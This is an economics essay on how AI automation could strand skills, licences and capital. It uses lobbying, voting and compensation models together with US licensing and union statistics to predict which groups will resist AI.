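# Stranded human and physical capital as a source of political resistance to AI automation

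## What it means for an asset to be stranded

A stranded asset is one that has lost much of its value earlier than its owner planned for, because technology, markets or policy changed. Utility regulators in the United States and Britain used the idea in the 1990s, when competition left power companies with plants that could no longer earn back their cost. From about 2011, investors and climate campaigners applied it to coal, oil and gas. Artificial intelligence (AI) extends it to skills and licences. Software that drafts contracts can lower the value of legal training, and software that drives cars can lower the value of a taxi licence. Some of the people who have paid for these assets may vote, lobby, sue or strike to get the technology banned or delayed. Whether they do, and whether they succeed, depends first on what they stand to lose.

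An asset is stranded when it suffers "unanticipated or premature write-downs, devaluations, or conversion to liabilities", according to a definition that Caldecott proposed with two colleagues. He later noted in *Introduction to Special Issue* (2017) that accountants speak of impairment, regulators speak of stranded costs and investors speak of financial loss. The definition was meant to cover all three. Caldecott also pointed out that stranding is an old and regular part of economic growth, as when railways stranded canals and steamships stranded sailing ships. He counts human capital, the skills and knowledge that raise a person's earnings and cannot be sold separately from that person, among the assets that past technologies stranded.

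Ordinary depreciation is a loss the owner planned for, and it can be very fast. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates that the rental value of a given version of an AI model falls by 3.2 log points a year, which leaves about 4% of the value after twelve months. A developer that expects this and earns its money back in the first months has no stranded asset. A bad investment also differs from a stranded asset, because it was unsound given what the owner could have known at the time. An example is buying a second printing press in a town with work for only one.

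Losing a job is also different from losing the value of a skill. A bookkeeper whose employer closes may find the same work at the same pay across the street, in which case the skill has kept its value. A translator's skill can lose value without any job loss, if the going rate halves. The two losses often come together. *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss* (Braxton and Taska, 2023) attributes 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. Workers who lacked the skills required by new jobs in their old occupation moved to lower-paid work in occupations that could still use what they knew.

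### Sunk cost, specificity, rent and quasi-rent

The standard example is a hypothetical printing press in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978). The owner leases the press to a publisher for $5,500 a day, of which $1,500 covers running it and $4,000 pays off its purchase. The press would bring in $1,000 a day if it were moved elsewhere.

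A cost is sunk when the owner cannot recover it by selling or moving the asset. Of the press's $4,000 daily cost, $3,000 is sunk. Asset specificity is the share of an asset's value that is lost when it moves to its next-best use, so the press has a specificity of 75%. Quasi-rent is income above what is needed to keep an already acquired asset in use. For the press it is $3,000 a day, which is $5,500 minus running costs and the $1,000 it could earn elsewhere. Rent is income above what was needed to bring the asset into that use originally. The press earns no rent, because its owner only breaks even at $5,500 a day.

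So an owner with no privilege can still have a great deal to lose. The owner does best to leave the press where it is at any price above $2,500 a day. If the price fell from $5,500 to $2,600, the owner would lose nearly all of the quasi-rent but would still keep the press running. Klein and his co-authors were describing a publisher who goes back on a deal once the press is installed, but a cheaper rival press would do the same damage without any broken promise.

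A hypothetical 45-year-old professional earns $120,000 a year and could earn $70,000 in the best alternative occupation. The quasi-rent on the professional skill is the $50,000 difference, and the skill's specificity is 42%, which is the quasi-rent as a share of current earnings. If training had cost $400,000 in fees and forgone wages by the start of a 40-year career, an extra $23,000 a year over that career would repay it at 5% interest. The remaining $27,000 a year is rent, which may come from unusual talent or from a rule that keeps other people out of the profession.

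The licence, also a made-up example, yields $50,000 a year after all wages and other costs, and the authorities gave it to its first holder for free. All of its income is rent. Klein and colleagues would say that such a licence has no quasi-rent, because the owner could transfer it to another user at no loss. That is right for a dispute between one owner and one customer. But when a new technology affects every user at once, the licence is completely specific because it has no other use.

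| | Press, per day | Skill, per year | Licence, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income after running costs | $4,000 | $120,000 | $50,000 |
| Income in next-best use | $1,000 | $70,000 | $0 |
| Quasi-rent | $3,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Specificity | 75% | 42% | 100% |
| Income needed to justify acquiring it | $4,000 | $93,000 | $0 |
| Rent | $0 | $27,000 | $50,000 |

The last column changes if the first holder sells the licence. A buyer who pays $1 million for it earns an ordinary 5% return, because the sale price has already given the seller the rent. When the limit on competition later collapses, the buyer bears the loss without ever having received the rent.

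### Stranding as a fall in present value

The present value of an asset is what its future income is worth today, with later income counting for less. For a loss of L dollars a year over n years at interest rate r, it is L × (1 − (1 + r)^−n) / r. If the 45-year-old has 20 working years left and AI removes the $50,000 premium for good, the loss at 5% is about $623,000. If retraining restores the old income after five years, it is about $216,000 plus the cost of the retraining. (These figures, and those for the licence below, are constructed.)

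At a 5% discount rate, a licence that brings in $50,000 a year forever is worth $50,000 / 0.05, or $1 million. If there is a 5% chance each year that the licence becomes worthless, its value drops to $50,000 / (0.05 + 0.05), or $500,000. The licence loses half its value even though no competitor has arrived and the holder's income hasn't fallen.

Debt makes this worse. A holder who borrowed $700,000 against the licence put in $300,000 of their own and now owes $200,000 more than it would sell for. At 5%, the interest is $35,000 a year, which the $50,000 income still covers, so the insolvency may go unnoticed until the loan falls due. A new lender, facing the same yearly chance that the collateral becomes worthless, would want about 10%, or $70,000 a year, which the income would not cover.

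The fullest account of how such losses unfold comes from climate economics. *Stranded Assets in the Transition to a Carbon-Free Economy* (van der Ploeg and Rezai, 2019) explains that an asset becomes stranded only if the conditions that make it profitable change unexpectedly and moving it to another use is costly or impossible. Otherwise, the owner would simply use it elsewhere. The paper compares a stranded asset to a ship on a sandbank, whose owner has to pay for a tow and repairs even if they restore all its earning power.

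Van der Ploeg and Rezai distinguish four kinds of stranding, which happen at different times. Asset prices drop as soon as investors learn of a future change, long before any plant closes. If investors doubt that the government will do what it has announced, this first drop is only partial, and another follows when the doubt fades. Later, the wells, pipelines and power stations lose their use, and some of the fuel stays in the ground permanently. After the Paris climate agreement of 2015, the American oil and gas share index fell by only 0.5%, though coal companies' shares fell more. One explanation van der Ploeg and Rezai offer is that investors thought politicians talk a lot and do little. They add that when the probability of a change rises gradually, prices adjust continually, which makes it hard to say exactly when an asset was stranded. In the licence example, a rise in the yearly chance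 from 5% to 10% reduces the value from $500,000 to about $333,000, again with no change in income.

The holder has a reason to act politically as soon as the asset's price starts to fall, and also gains from delay. Van der Ploeg and Rezai argue that postponing a carbon tax preserves some shareholder wealth that imposing it at once would destroy, which gives owners ample incentive to obstruct it. If the licence would otherwise become worthless today, a ten-year postponement is worth about $386,000 to its holder, even if the holder is certain to lose in the end.

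### Why human capital is different

A licence holder who thinks the risk is too high can sell for $500,000 and leave the remaining risk with the buyer, but nobody can sell a medical degree. A lender can't repossess one either, so a graduate who borrowed to train keeps both the debt and the devalued skill.

Spreading the risk is hardly easier. Kaplow (2003) notes in *Transition Policy* that large companies with many shareholders are nearly indifferent to any single risk, while individuals generally are not. One of his examples is the decision to go to medical school, whose payoff depends on future tax law, public reimbursement rates, immigration rules and malpractice law. A surgeon can't spread that risk across many careers the way a pension fund can spread its money across a thousand firms. Most of the investment in a surgeon's career also comes before the first full salary.

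The remaining option is insurance, but a private insurer would find it hard to tell whether a policyholder's income fell because of AI or because the policyholder, once insured, had less reason to work (economists call this moral hazard). Many policyholders would also lose income at the same time. *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change* (Shavell, 2014) gives such simultaneous losses as the main reason insurance against changes in the law is largely unavailable. The same reasoning seems to apply to AI, because a system that can do one translator's work can do most translators' work.

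A post on "robots took most jobs insurance" at Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog, treats the obstacle as smaller. It proposes assets that pay out if machines take most jobs, and prices cover against a 1% yearly risk of losing a $30,000 job at about $300 a year. That is the fair price for replacing a single year's wage, and covering the whole $623,000 in the example above at the same risk would cost over $6,000 a year. In a British survey of June 2025 that Briah reported in *Young workers desire protection against job loss to AI*, about 63% of workers aged 18 to 34 said they would buy insurance against losing their job to AI if it existed. *Resilient by Design* (Marinescu, 2025) proposes that government provide such protection through extended unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance.

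Workers could also buy shares in AI companies to offset what they lose as employees. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) finds that this would offset only part of the loss, because much of the gain from AI goes to private capital that ordinary households cannot buy. In the paper's model, a cautious household may rationally choose to block AI development even when it would benefit society as a whole, because a loss the household cannot insure against matters more to it than a larger expected gain. This result is theoretical and is not evidence that households behave this way, but it does mean that people with stranded skills could oppose AI without being mistaken about what it will bring.

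### Whether a foreseeable loss counts

*The Myth of “Stranded Assets” in Climate Protection*, published by RIFS Potsdam, rejects the term "stranded assets". It argues that nothing about climate change is unanticipated and that climate policy is overdue, so an energy company that writes down a coal plant has made a bad investment in willful ignorance of the risks. It says such companies leave behind "abandoned liabilities", like the toxic remains of the whaling stations on South Georgia.

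The objection has force, but it confuses knowing that a change may come with knowing when. Kaplow accepts that a change known with certainty in advance produces no transition loss, but a change that is less than certain does produce one. The buyer who pays $500,000 for the licence knows the change has a 5% chance of happening each year, and still loses everything if it happens. Even specialists have been inconsistent about whether to call such changes anticipated. The abstract of van der Ploeg and Rezai's 2019 paper refers to "anticipated" breakthroughs in renewable technology, but the same phrase in the 2020 journal version reads "unanticipated".

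Whether an owner should be compensated depends on whether they have already been paid for bearing the risk. The buyer at $500,000 earns 10% a year when a safe asset pays 5%, and the difference is payment for the risk, so compensating this buyer after the loss would mean paying them twice. The buyer at $1 million got no such premium. American lawyers and economists argued over this when electricity markets opened to competition. Sidak and Spulber (1996), in *Deregulatory Takings and Breach of the Regulatory Contract*, based the case for compensation on the expectations that had led utilities to invest. Boyd (1996), in *The “Regulatory Compact” and Implicit Contracts*, answered that utilities had long written minimum terms and cancellation payments into their contracts with customers, which they would not have needed if they had believed they were guaranteed to recover their costs. He would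 allow compensation only in a narrow set of circumstances, and then generally only in part.

Kaplow goes further and thinks the appeal to expectations is circular. Owners will expect compensation only if governments usually provide it, and what governments usually do doesn't settle what they ought to do. He would look at incentives instead. People who expect relief after floods build too much on flood plains, and people who expect relief from reform likewise invest too much in whatever the reform will devalue. Shavell gives the reply most relevant to workers, which is that there is a case for softening the change itself where nobody can buy insurance. He discusses delay and exemptions for existing holders among the ways this happens in practice.

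Someone who began legal training in 2003 could hardly have planned for software that drafts contracts, while someone who begins in 2026 can, so the earlier entrant has a better claim to compensation for income lost to AI. But the later entrant has at least as strong a motive to seek restrictions on it. Once both have paid for their training, a given fall in yearly income costs the later entrant at least as much, because they have more working years ahead.

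## Theory: why holders of threatened assets organise, and why they are hard to pay off

A person who stands to lose a great deal from AI may still do nothing about it, because lobbying takes time and money, while a restriction protects every holder of the asset, including those who did nothing to win it. Economists call this problem free-riding, and Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) is the classic account of it. Large groups whose members each have a little at stake usually can't overcome it, but a small group whose members each have a lot at stake often can, because one member may find it worthwhile to lobby even if the others don't, and everyone can see who hasn't contributed. So if a technology takes a lot from a few people and gives a little to everyone else, the few tend to have the better lobby. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) gives this as one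 of the usual explanations for why governments fail to adopt policies that would raise total income.

Olson's argument applies to concentrated winners as well as concentrated losers. If AI halved the incomes of ten thousand freelance translators who never meet, and most of the gain went to a few large publishers that each saved millions, the winners would be the concentrated group. Some losers already belong to an organisation built for another purpose, such as a union or a professional body that collects dues, and can use it to oppose a new technology with little extra effort or expense.

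### A lobbying contest

Economists often model lobbying as a contest in which each side's chance of winning is its share of total spending. If the losers from a technology spend x and the winners spend y, the losers get their restriction with probability x / (x + y). Suppose the restriction would save the losers 100, and the winners behave as if it would cost them 30. The losers choose x to maximise 100x / (x + y) − x, and the winners choose y to maximise 30y / (x + y) − y. Each side spends until another dollar would improve its expected outcome by only a dollar, which happens when 100y = (x + y)² and 30x = (x + y)². Dividing the equations gives x / y = 100 / 30, so each side's share of the spending equals its share of the stakes. The losers spend about 17.8, the winners spend about 5.3, and the losers get their restriction with probability 100 / 130, or about 77%.

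If the winners are ten firms that each gain 30 from the technology and don't coordinate, they will behave as if their total gain were 30 rather than 300. Each firm counts only its own gain when it decides whether to spend another dollar, so the ten together spend no more than one would alone. Society would be 200 better off with the technology but goes without it 77% of the time, an expected loss of about 154. The two sides also use up 23 on lobbying.

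| | Stake the losers act on | Stake the winners act on | Chance of restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losers organised, winners are ten separate firms | 100 | 30 | 77% |
| Both sides organised | 100 | 300 | 25% |
| Losers organised, winners are 1,000 separate households | 100 | 0.3 | 99.7% |
| Losers are 20 separate firms, winners are ten | 5 | 30 | 14% |

In every row, the losers would lose 100 and the winners would gain 300. The results differ only because of who has organised, which is assumed in the contest.

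The contest also assumes that both sides can afford what they want to spend. If the losers' income has fallen so far that they can spend only 5, the winners do best by spending about 7.2, and the chance of restriction drops to 41% although the losers still have 100 at stake. Econlib's *AI vs the Rent Seekers* applies this reasoning to tax advisers, who benefit from a complicated tax code. If AI can handle a complicated return at a fraction of the cost, the advisers will have less revenue and so less money to lobby against a simpler code.

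Berggren (2026), in *An Interest-Group Theory of AI-Tool Governance in Science*, uses a contest of this kind to explain the rules that journals, funders and university departments set for AI tools in research. Publications, grants and promotions depend largely on rank. A scientist whose output rises by 10% with AI falls behind colleagues whose output rises by 40%, and can rationally lobby for a restriction even though their own output has risen. Such lobbying partly wins rank, which one scientist can gain only at another's expense, so the rules can end up stricter than is good for science. Berggren expects the effect to be strongest where the bodies that set the rules have wide discretion and scientists can't easily take their work elsewhere. This is a theoretical result about what self-interest could produce. A journal worried about fabricated references might adopt the same rule, so nobody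 can infer the motive from the rule alone. Berggren derives predictions intended to tell the two explanations apart.

### Why a licence is hard to abolish

People who defend a licence have often gained nothing from it. Tullock (1975), in *The Transitional Gains Trap*, observed that many government programmes designed to help an industry don't seem to make it prosperous. He argued that the first holders receive the whole gain and later holders pay full price for it, like the buyer of the $1 million licence in the previous section. Moorhouse (1984), in *Is Tullock Correct about Sunday Closing Laws?*, quotes Tullock as saying that these later holders "usually will be injured by cancellation of the original gift".

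Abolishing licences gradually still hurts their holders. If the government announces that the $1 million licence will become worthless in ten years, its value falls that day to $386,000, the present value of ten years of income, and the holder loses $614,000. Kay (2004), in *nobody wins when there are too few taxis*, wonders who would buy an asset certain to depreciate, and thinks a phase-out might cause existing taxi operators large losses while increasing supply only a little.

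Kay calls Dublin's solution ingenious. The city was short of taxis and gave new licences to established operators, who could sell them to newcomers. In a hypothetical case, an operator with a licence worth €100,000 receives a second one. The operator breaks even if the price falls to €50,000 but loses €40,000 if it falls to €30,000. The possibility of such a loss fits Kay's judgement that the scheme moderated the problem without eliminating it.

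Tullock's argument assumes that current holders paid the full value of the rent. It applies less well to someone who received a licence for free, and hardly at all to someone who bought at a discount because the risk of abolition was already obvious. The trap explains why governments don't repeal a limit on competition, and Kay even called the bad effects of restrictive licensing irreversible. The bigger difficulty in applying the argument to AI is that a new technology can supply the same service without being subject to the limit, so the licence loses its value without any repeal.

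Delay hurts whichever side needs the government to act. If the law reserves legal advice for licensed lawyers, a company that wants to sell such advice from an AI system needs a change in the law or a favourable ruling, so delay protects the lawyers. Most translators have no such legal protection and would have to win a new restriction, so in their case delay helps the AI company.

### Sunk costs and declining industries

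Governments are known for backing failing industries when they try to back promising ones. Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud (2007), in *Entry and Asymmetric Lobbying*, note that the most protected sectors in the United States and Europe, including textiles, steel and shipbuilding, had been in decline for decades. If lobbying money buys protection, this is odd, because growing industries have more money and politicians should value it just as much.

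Their explanation depends on sunk costs. Consider the professional from the previous section, who could earn $70,000 in another occupation and whose training pays for itself only at $93,000 or more. Suppose that AI pushes pay in the profession down to $75,000 and that a restriction on AI would bring it back to $90,000. Existing members gain $15,000 a year each, and they keep it, because nobody new will train for a job that pays less than $93,000. In a growing occupation with open entry, pay is already about $93,000. A restriction that raised it to $108,000 would attract new trainees until it fell back, and the members who had paid for the lobbying would have little to show for it. (Long training slows this down, so they would enjoy the higher pay for a few years.)

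In Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud's formal model, demand for each industry's product switches at random between high and low. Firms pay an entry cost they can't recover, and the government cares about both political contributions and general welfare. If no new firm can enter, every industry lobbies whether its demand is high or low. With free entry, there is one equilibrium in which only industries with low demand lobby and another in which all industries do. When demand is low, firms are worse off in the second equilibrium because lobbying in good times has attracted too many competitors. Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud also show that firms would never start lobbying in good times if newcomers could avoid contributing for even a short while.

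An extension of the model covers a permanent fall in demand, the closest case to a technology that isn't going away. The industry lobbies and gets protection, but firms keep leaving. Protection only makes the industry last longer.

The model's weak point is its assumption that every industry is already perfectly organised. Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud recognise how much depends on this, and report that the real wages of unskilled American workers fell substantially in the 1980s but only a small, well-organised subset, such as clothing workers, got much help. They also cite a study of American trade barriers by Gawande and Bandyopadhyay, which found that greater import competition went with more protection in organised industries and less in unorganised ones. These findings count against a rival explanation that governments protect losers out of sympathy, since sympathy should extend to losers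 without a lobby.

There is less direct evidence for the sunk-cost mechanism. The paper describes unfinished work on American data in which falling demand was associated with more lobbying only where capital was hard to recover, and only in some versions of the analysis.

Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud suggest that the same reasoning would explain lobbying by workers whose skills are specific to a declining industry. They make an exception for groups that control entry into their own field, such as medicine and labour unions. Such a group keeps the gains from lobbying in good times as well as bad. A medical association's opposition to AI is therefore weaker evidence that its members expect to lose from it than the same opposition from an occupation anyone can join.

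### Old skills and political power

Skilled workers can also block a technology by voting. In the model in *Choosing Not To Grow* (Krusell and Rios-Rull 1992), people live for three periods, and those who work with one technology for the first two can manage others who use it in the third. Managers earn more when more workers are available. A new technology draws young people away to learn it, so managers of the old one vote against it, as do middle-aged workers on their way to becoming managers. The young favour it because it will make them more productive. Older workers who never specialised tend to favour it too, because the young people who leave to learn it stop competing with them for ordinary jobs.

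Voters can impose a 100% tax on new technologies, which amounts to a ban. Depending on how many people have old skills at the start, the economy either adopts new technologies forever or stops adopting them altogether. The skills of the middle-aged matter most, because they have already invested in them and haven't yet earned the return. In the published version, *Vested Interests in a Positive Theory of Stagnation and Growth* (1996), the typical outcome is a long cycle in which incumbents keep new technologies out until enough incumbents have left the economy, and innovation then resumes.

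Krusell and Rios-Rull's real-world example is computerised typesetting, which workers trained in the old methods managed to delay in several industrial countries. In their model, a technology can be blocked as well as delayed, partly because the model contains only one economy, so a country that bans a technology never has to compete with one that has adopted it. The model also rules out payments from winners to losers. Krusell and Rios-Rull acknowledge that allowing such payments might fundamentally alter the predictions, but defend the assumption by arguing that governments have trouble committing to transfer programmes.

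Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*, doubt that people whose incomes are threatened by a technology often block it. The Luddites, English textile workers who had lost their work to machines, tried hard and failed. Acemoglu and Robinson also argue that a group powerful enough to stop a new technology should usually be able to allow it and tax the proceeds, which would make the group richer. They conclude that groups block a technology when it threatens their political power, because a group that loses power can no longer collect the tax.

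In their model, an incumbent monopolist also controls the government. Blocking a rival's better technology costs C and preserves the monopoly profit, P. The monopolist stays in power with probability q after blocking and with the lower (or equal) probability s after letting the technology in. Power brings in T from taxing citizens and, if the rival is operating, a further R from taxing the rival. The monopolist blocks if

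(q − s)T + P − sR > C.

With T = 50, P = 20, R = 30 and C = 5, the left side is 20 − 30 = −10 if power is secure either way (q = s = 1), and the monopolist lets the technology in. If the technology halves the chance of staying in power (q = 1, s = 0.5), the left side is 25 + 20 − 15 = 30, and the monopolist blocks it, although the threatened profit is still 20.

Acemoglu and Robinson use the model to interpret nineteenth-century Europe. Landowners stood to lose from industrialisation in Britain, Germany, Russia and Austria-Hungary, but they obstructed it only in Russia and Austria-Hungary, where they feared revolution. In 1850 Britain had 9,797 km of railway track and Germany had 5,856 km, while the Russian empire had 501 km and the Habsburg empire had 1,357 km. Acemoglu and Robinson call their explanation speculative, and four cases can't establish it. *Economic Backwardness in Political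 Perspective*, their later paper (2002), adds that elites block development only when they face little political competition and their power is at risk.

People with threatened skills can still affect the course of AI in a democracy, because many organisations have a narrow kind of power that the model leaves out. A bar association, for example, may be able to keep AI systems from giving legal advice, but it has no authority to tax the companies that make them. This resolves Acemoglu and Robinson's puzzle for such a body, which blocks because it has no other way to get anything.

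Jeff Colgan, Jessica Green and Tom Hale proposed in 2020 that political power follows the value of assets. They distinguish holders of assets that cause climate change, such as coal mines, from holders of assets that climate change endangers, such as beachfront houses. A policy that lowers the value of one side's assets weakens that side in the next political fight, which makes further policies of the same kind easier to pass.

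In *Asset Revaluation and Beyond*, Paterson accepts that climate politics is a conflict over who loses, but doubts that owners of assets threatened by climate change will matter much. He argues that by the time the danger is bad enough to mobilise them, it is too late to save their property. The Netherlands and the Maldives are both very exposed to rising seas, and Paterson finds that neither has led in cutting its own emissions. He expects the owners of assets that a transition creates, such as wind farms, to matter more, because they gain an income to defend.

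The AI equivalents of a wind farm are data centres, the skills of people who have built their work around AI, and AI companies, which *Regulating AI* (Callander 2025) describes as a new interest group. If Paterson is right, opponents of AI have the most influence before these assets exist in large numbers. He also objects that a theory of assets leaves out what work means to people. It would not explain why people in coal towns mourn more than lost wages, or why opponents of new mines in Britain often come from mining families.

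### Why the winners can't simply pay

If AI would give the winners 300 and cost the holders of some asset 100, both would be better off if the winners paid the holders 150. Such bargains are rarer than you might expect, partly because the gains come later than the losses. The winners can promise to pay out of their future income, but once the technology is in place they have no reason to keep the promise. Acemoglu and Robinson think powerful groups block change because nobody can credibly commit to compensating them afterwards. Munger (2018), in *Tullock and the welfare costs of corruption*, gives the same explanation for the persistence of Tullock's trap. He adds that when officials live on bribes, reformers cannot borrow against the future surplus to buy them out in advance.

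The compensation that holders must be promised rises quickly as they grow more doubtful that it will be paid. Holders who stand to lose 100 need a promise of at least 200 if they think there is a 50% chance of payment. If they think the chance is 30%, they need about 333, which is more than the winners will gain, so no bargain is possible.

A government can make payment more certain by handing over something of value at the start, as Dublin did, or by writing the payments into law and contracts, as Germany did for its coal companies. But holders can break promises too, by taking the money and continuing to lobby for a restriction. The government can easily prevent this when the asset is a licence, by taking the licence back in exchange for the payment. But a translator who accepts a payment still has the skill, the vote and an interest in keeping AI out.

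Governments would also find it hard to know whom to pay. Unlike a tradable licence, a skill has no recorded owner or past price, and the previous section described why an insurer would struggle to tell whether AI had caused a fall in someone's income. Suppose that 400 out of 1,000 translators will each lose $100,000 because of AI, and that the government can't tell which ones. Compensating them in full means paying all 1,000, at a cost of $100 million for $40 million of losses. The government could pay each translator $40,000 instead, but the 400 would still be $60,000 short and have reason to resist. None of the models above includes this problem.

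The people affected may not know how they will fare either. Fernandez and Rodrik show how this can defeat a reform that most people would have liked. Imagine 100 voters, of whom 51 will gain 5 each and 49 will lose 1 each. The total gain is 255 − 49 = 206. Everyone knows who 49 of the winners are. The remaining 51 voters consist of 2 winners and 49 losers, and none of them knows which group they are in. Each of them expects

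(2 × 5 − 49 × 1) / 51 = −0.76,

so all 51 vote no, and the reform fails by 51 votes to 49. If the two unidentified winners had known who they were, it would have passed by the same margin. Nobody in the example is irrational or afraid of risk.

Compensating the losers could get the reform passed. A levy of 0.96 on each of the 51 winners would pay 1 to each of the 49 losers, so nobody would lose and each undecided voter would expect to gain about 0.16. But once the reform has passed, the 51 winners know who they are and outnumber the losers, so they can vote to abolish the levy. Voters who foresee this will treat the compensation as worthless and reject the reform. Fernandez and Rodrik mention this danger in their conclusion but don't model it.

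On this argument, such uncertainty favours the status quo over time. It can also lead people to accept a reform that most of them will regret, but they then find out and can reverse it. If they reject a reform they would have liked, they never find that out and keep rejecting it. The historical evidence cited is trade reform in Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey, where authoritarian governments imposed it against the wishes of business, which later became its strongest defender.

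Ciccone (2004), in a comment also titled *Resistance to Reform*, shows that the bias towards the status quo doesn't follow even from Fernandez and Rodrik's own model, because people adapt to a reform once it has passed. Suppose that moving into a growing industry raises a worker's income by 5 but costs 3 for retraining and another 3 that the worker can discover only after retraining. If the worker knew both costs in advance, they would stay put and might well vote against the reform. Otherwise, the worker may retrain and then discover the second cost. The retraining money is already spent by then, and the remaining cost of 3 is less than the gain of 5, so the worker moves anyway and from then on will vote to keep the reform.

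Ciccone's point limits the argument without refuting the voting example, which correctly shows that a beneficial reform can fail this way. For AI, the point suggests that timing matters a great deal. People may vote to keep AI out while they don't know how it will affect them, then vote to retain it once they have rearranged their work around it, even if they would have been better off had it never arrived.

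### Five predictions

The models differ on who tries to block new technology and how often they succeed. The five predictions below, which rest on these models and some added assumptions, cover where and when to look for resistance to AI and what form to expect.

1. **Resistance is strongest where assets are specific, undiversified, indebted and organised.** The role of specificity follows from Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud and from Krusell and Rios-Rull, since someone who can take an asset elsewhere loses little. The lobbying contest shows how much organisation matters. The other two conditions need further assumptions. Lack of diversification matters only if people dislike risk or have one asset that dominates their political interests, and the voters in Fernandez and Rodrik's argument needn't dislike risk at all. Debt could work in either direction. It can turn a bad year into ruin, but it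 also takes money away from lobbying, and a borrower who expects to go bankrupt anyway may leave the fight to the lender.

2. **Resistance peaks when holders can foresee the loss but their assets still bring in money and influence.** A holder who sees no threat has no reason to act, and the contest with a limited budget shows why a holder whose income has gone may no longer be able to. Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud's model alone would predict the most lobbying after demand has fallen, because their firms can always afford to contribute. The prediction therefore depends on holders paying for politics out of current income. It is most likely to fail for groups whose influence comes from votes or strikes, which cost less to keep up.

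3. **Holders with a legal veto seek restriction first, and compensation once the loss looks certain.** No model here derives this sequence. Acemoglu and Robinson's would suggest the reverse for holders who are secure in power, who should let the technology in and take a share. The prediction assumes that holders distrust promises and compare any offer with what they could get by fighting. In the contest above, fighting is worth about 59 to the losers when they have a 77% chance of winning, after subtracting what they spend. It is worth about 36 when their budget is 5 and their chance is 41%. They would turn down a certain payment of 45 in the first case and take it in the second.

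4. **Governments compensate documented property more than skill.** This rests on the problem of verifying losses, which lies outside the formal models. Tullock's argument explains why abolishing a licence hurts its holder, but it gives no reason to expect that the holder will be paid. Evidence for the prediction would also be open to other interpretations, because owners of licences and power stations often have better lobbies than workers do, and many legal systems protect property more strongly than earnings. The best test would compare property owners and workers in the same industry who are equally well organised.

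5. **Unorganised losers appear in voting more than in policy.** The second half follows from Olson and from the contest, in which 20 firms acting separately win only 14% of the time. The first half assumes that people connect their losses with a party or a ballot question, which they may not do if they blame immigration or trade for what a machine did. It also assumes that the losers are a minority or live scattered across many districts. If they are a majority and vote on the technology directly, as in Fernandez and Rodrik's example, they can stop it without any organisation.

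## Measurements: who holds assets that AI could strand

If resistance to AI is strongest where assets are specific and their owners are undiversified, indebted and organised, it should be possible to predict who will resist. That requires distinguishing three quantities. AI exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or change. Expected loss is the chance that an asset loses value multiplied by the size of the loss. Realised loss is income or resale value that has already gone. The hypothetical 45-year-old professional from the first section might have an exposure score of 60%. If there is a one-in-five chance that AI will wipe out the $50,000 annual premium, which has a present value of $623,000, the expected loss is about $125,000. The realised loss is zero while the salary remains $120,000.

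### The holders

About 35 million Americans, 21.6% of workers, had a government licence to practise an occupation in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages*. The share was 71.3% among healthcare practitioners, 59.8% in legal occupations (which include paralegals) and 48.3% in education, but only 6.4% in computing and mathematics. The shares who need a licence for their job can differ a little from these, since a programmer, for example, may have kept an estate agent's licence from an earlier job. Another 6.9% of computing and mathematical workers had only a certification from a private body, which may help them get hired but doesn't legally bar others from the work.

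The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) counted 14.7 million union members in 2025, or 10% of wage and salary workers. The membership rate was 32.9% in the public sector and 5.9% in the private sector. These figures exclude the self-employed, including freelance translators. They also understate how well organised lawyers and doctors are, because a bar association or medical society can lobby without being a union.

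The percentages in the table below are the bureau's figures for the United States, rounded. The entries for specificity and debt are rough judgements.

| Asset | Owner | Specificity | Debt | Organisation | Legal protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional training and a licence to practise | Lawyers, doctors | High | Often student loans, sometimes a loan to buy into a practice | Strong professional bodies; unions include 7% of legal workers and 12% of health practitioners | 60% of legal workers and 71% of health practitioners have a licence |
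| Programming experience | Experienced programmers | Moderate | Varies | 4% of computing workers in unions | 6% of computing workers have a licence |
| Command of two languages and a subject | Translators | High | Varies | Many work alone; 7% of arts and media employees in unions | 10% of arts and media workers have a licence |
| Knowledge of office procedures | Clerks, secretaries | Moderate | Few savings to fall back on | 9% in unions | 9% have a licence |
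| A degree with little experience | Recent graduates | Low at first, higher as they specialise | Often high compared with income | Weak | None until they qualify |
| Equipment, software and client contracts | Call centres, studios, software vendors | Low for offices and computers, high for custom software | Business loans and leases | Trade associations; large firms can lobby alone | Contracts and copyright, which don't stop a cheaper rival |
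| A licence limited in number | Taxi medallion owners | Complete when a technology affects every user | Heavy if bought on credit | Owners' associations | A cap on numbers, if it covers the new technology |

Licensed professionals and medallion owners come closest to meeting all the conditions for strong resistance. Recent graduates may have debt but lack organisation. Programmers are an awkward case for the theory because they have a lot of money at stake but very few unions and almost no legal barrier to defend.

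### What a specific skill is worth

Skills have no observable resale price, so economists study people who have lost the jobs in which they used them. They usually compare the later earnings of workers who lost their jobs in a plant closure or mass layoff with those of similar workers who kept theirs. They use closures and mass layoffs because these job losses have little to do with a worker's own performance. The earnings gap that remains after the displaced workers find new jobs is an estimate of the value that didn't carry over.

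Displaced workers often have large and lasting earnings losses, according to the research reviewed in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026). In one study, young displaced men initially earned 18.3% less than they otherwise would have, and still earned 9.1% less after five years. Older workers had lasting losses of 10% to 18%, and workers with many years at the same employer could be worse off for up to 20 years. Another study found that a 10-point increase in the transferability of a worker's skills was associated with 1% to 4% smaller earnings losses.

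It isn't clear whether educated workers lose more when displaced. Manning and Aguirre cite a finding that wages fell by 20% among displaced workers with a bachelor's degree and by only 3% among high school dropouts, but a Swedish study found smaller losses among the more educated. For the hypothetical professional earning $120,000, a 20% loss would be $24,000 a year, or about $299,000 in present value over 20 years. That is less than half the $623,000 loss in the original example, where the professional had to leave the occupation for good. Many displaced workers find another job in the same line of work, so the average loss among displaced workers understates the loss when no employer wants a worker's skill any more.

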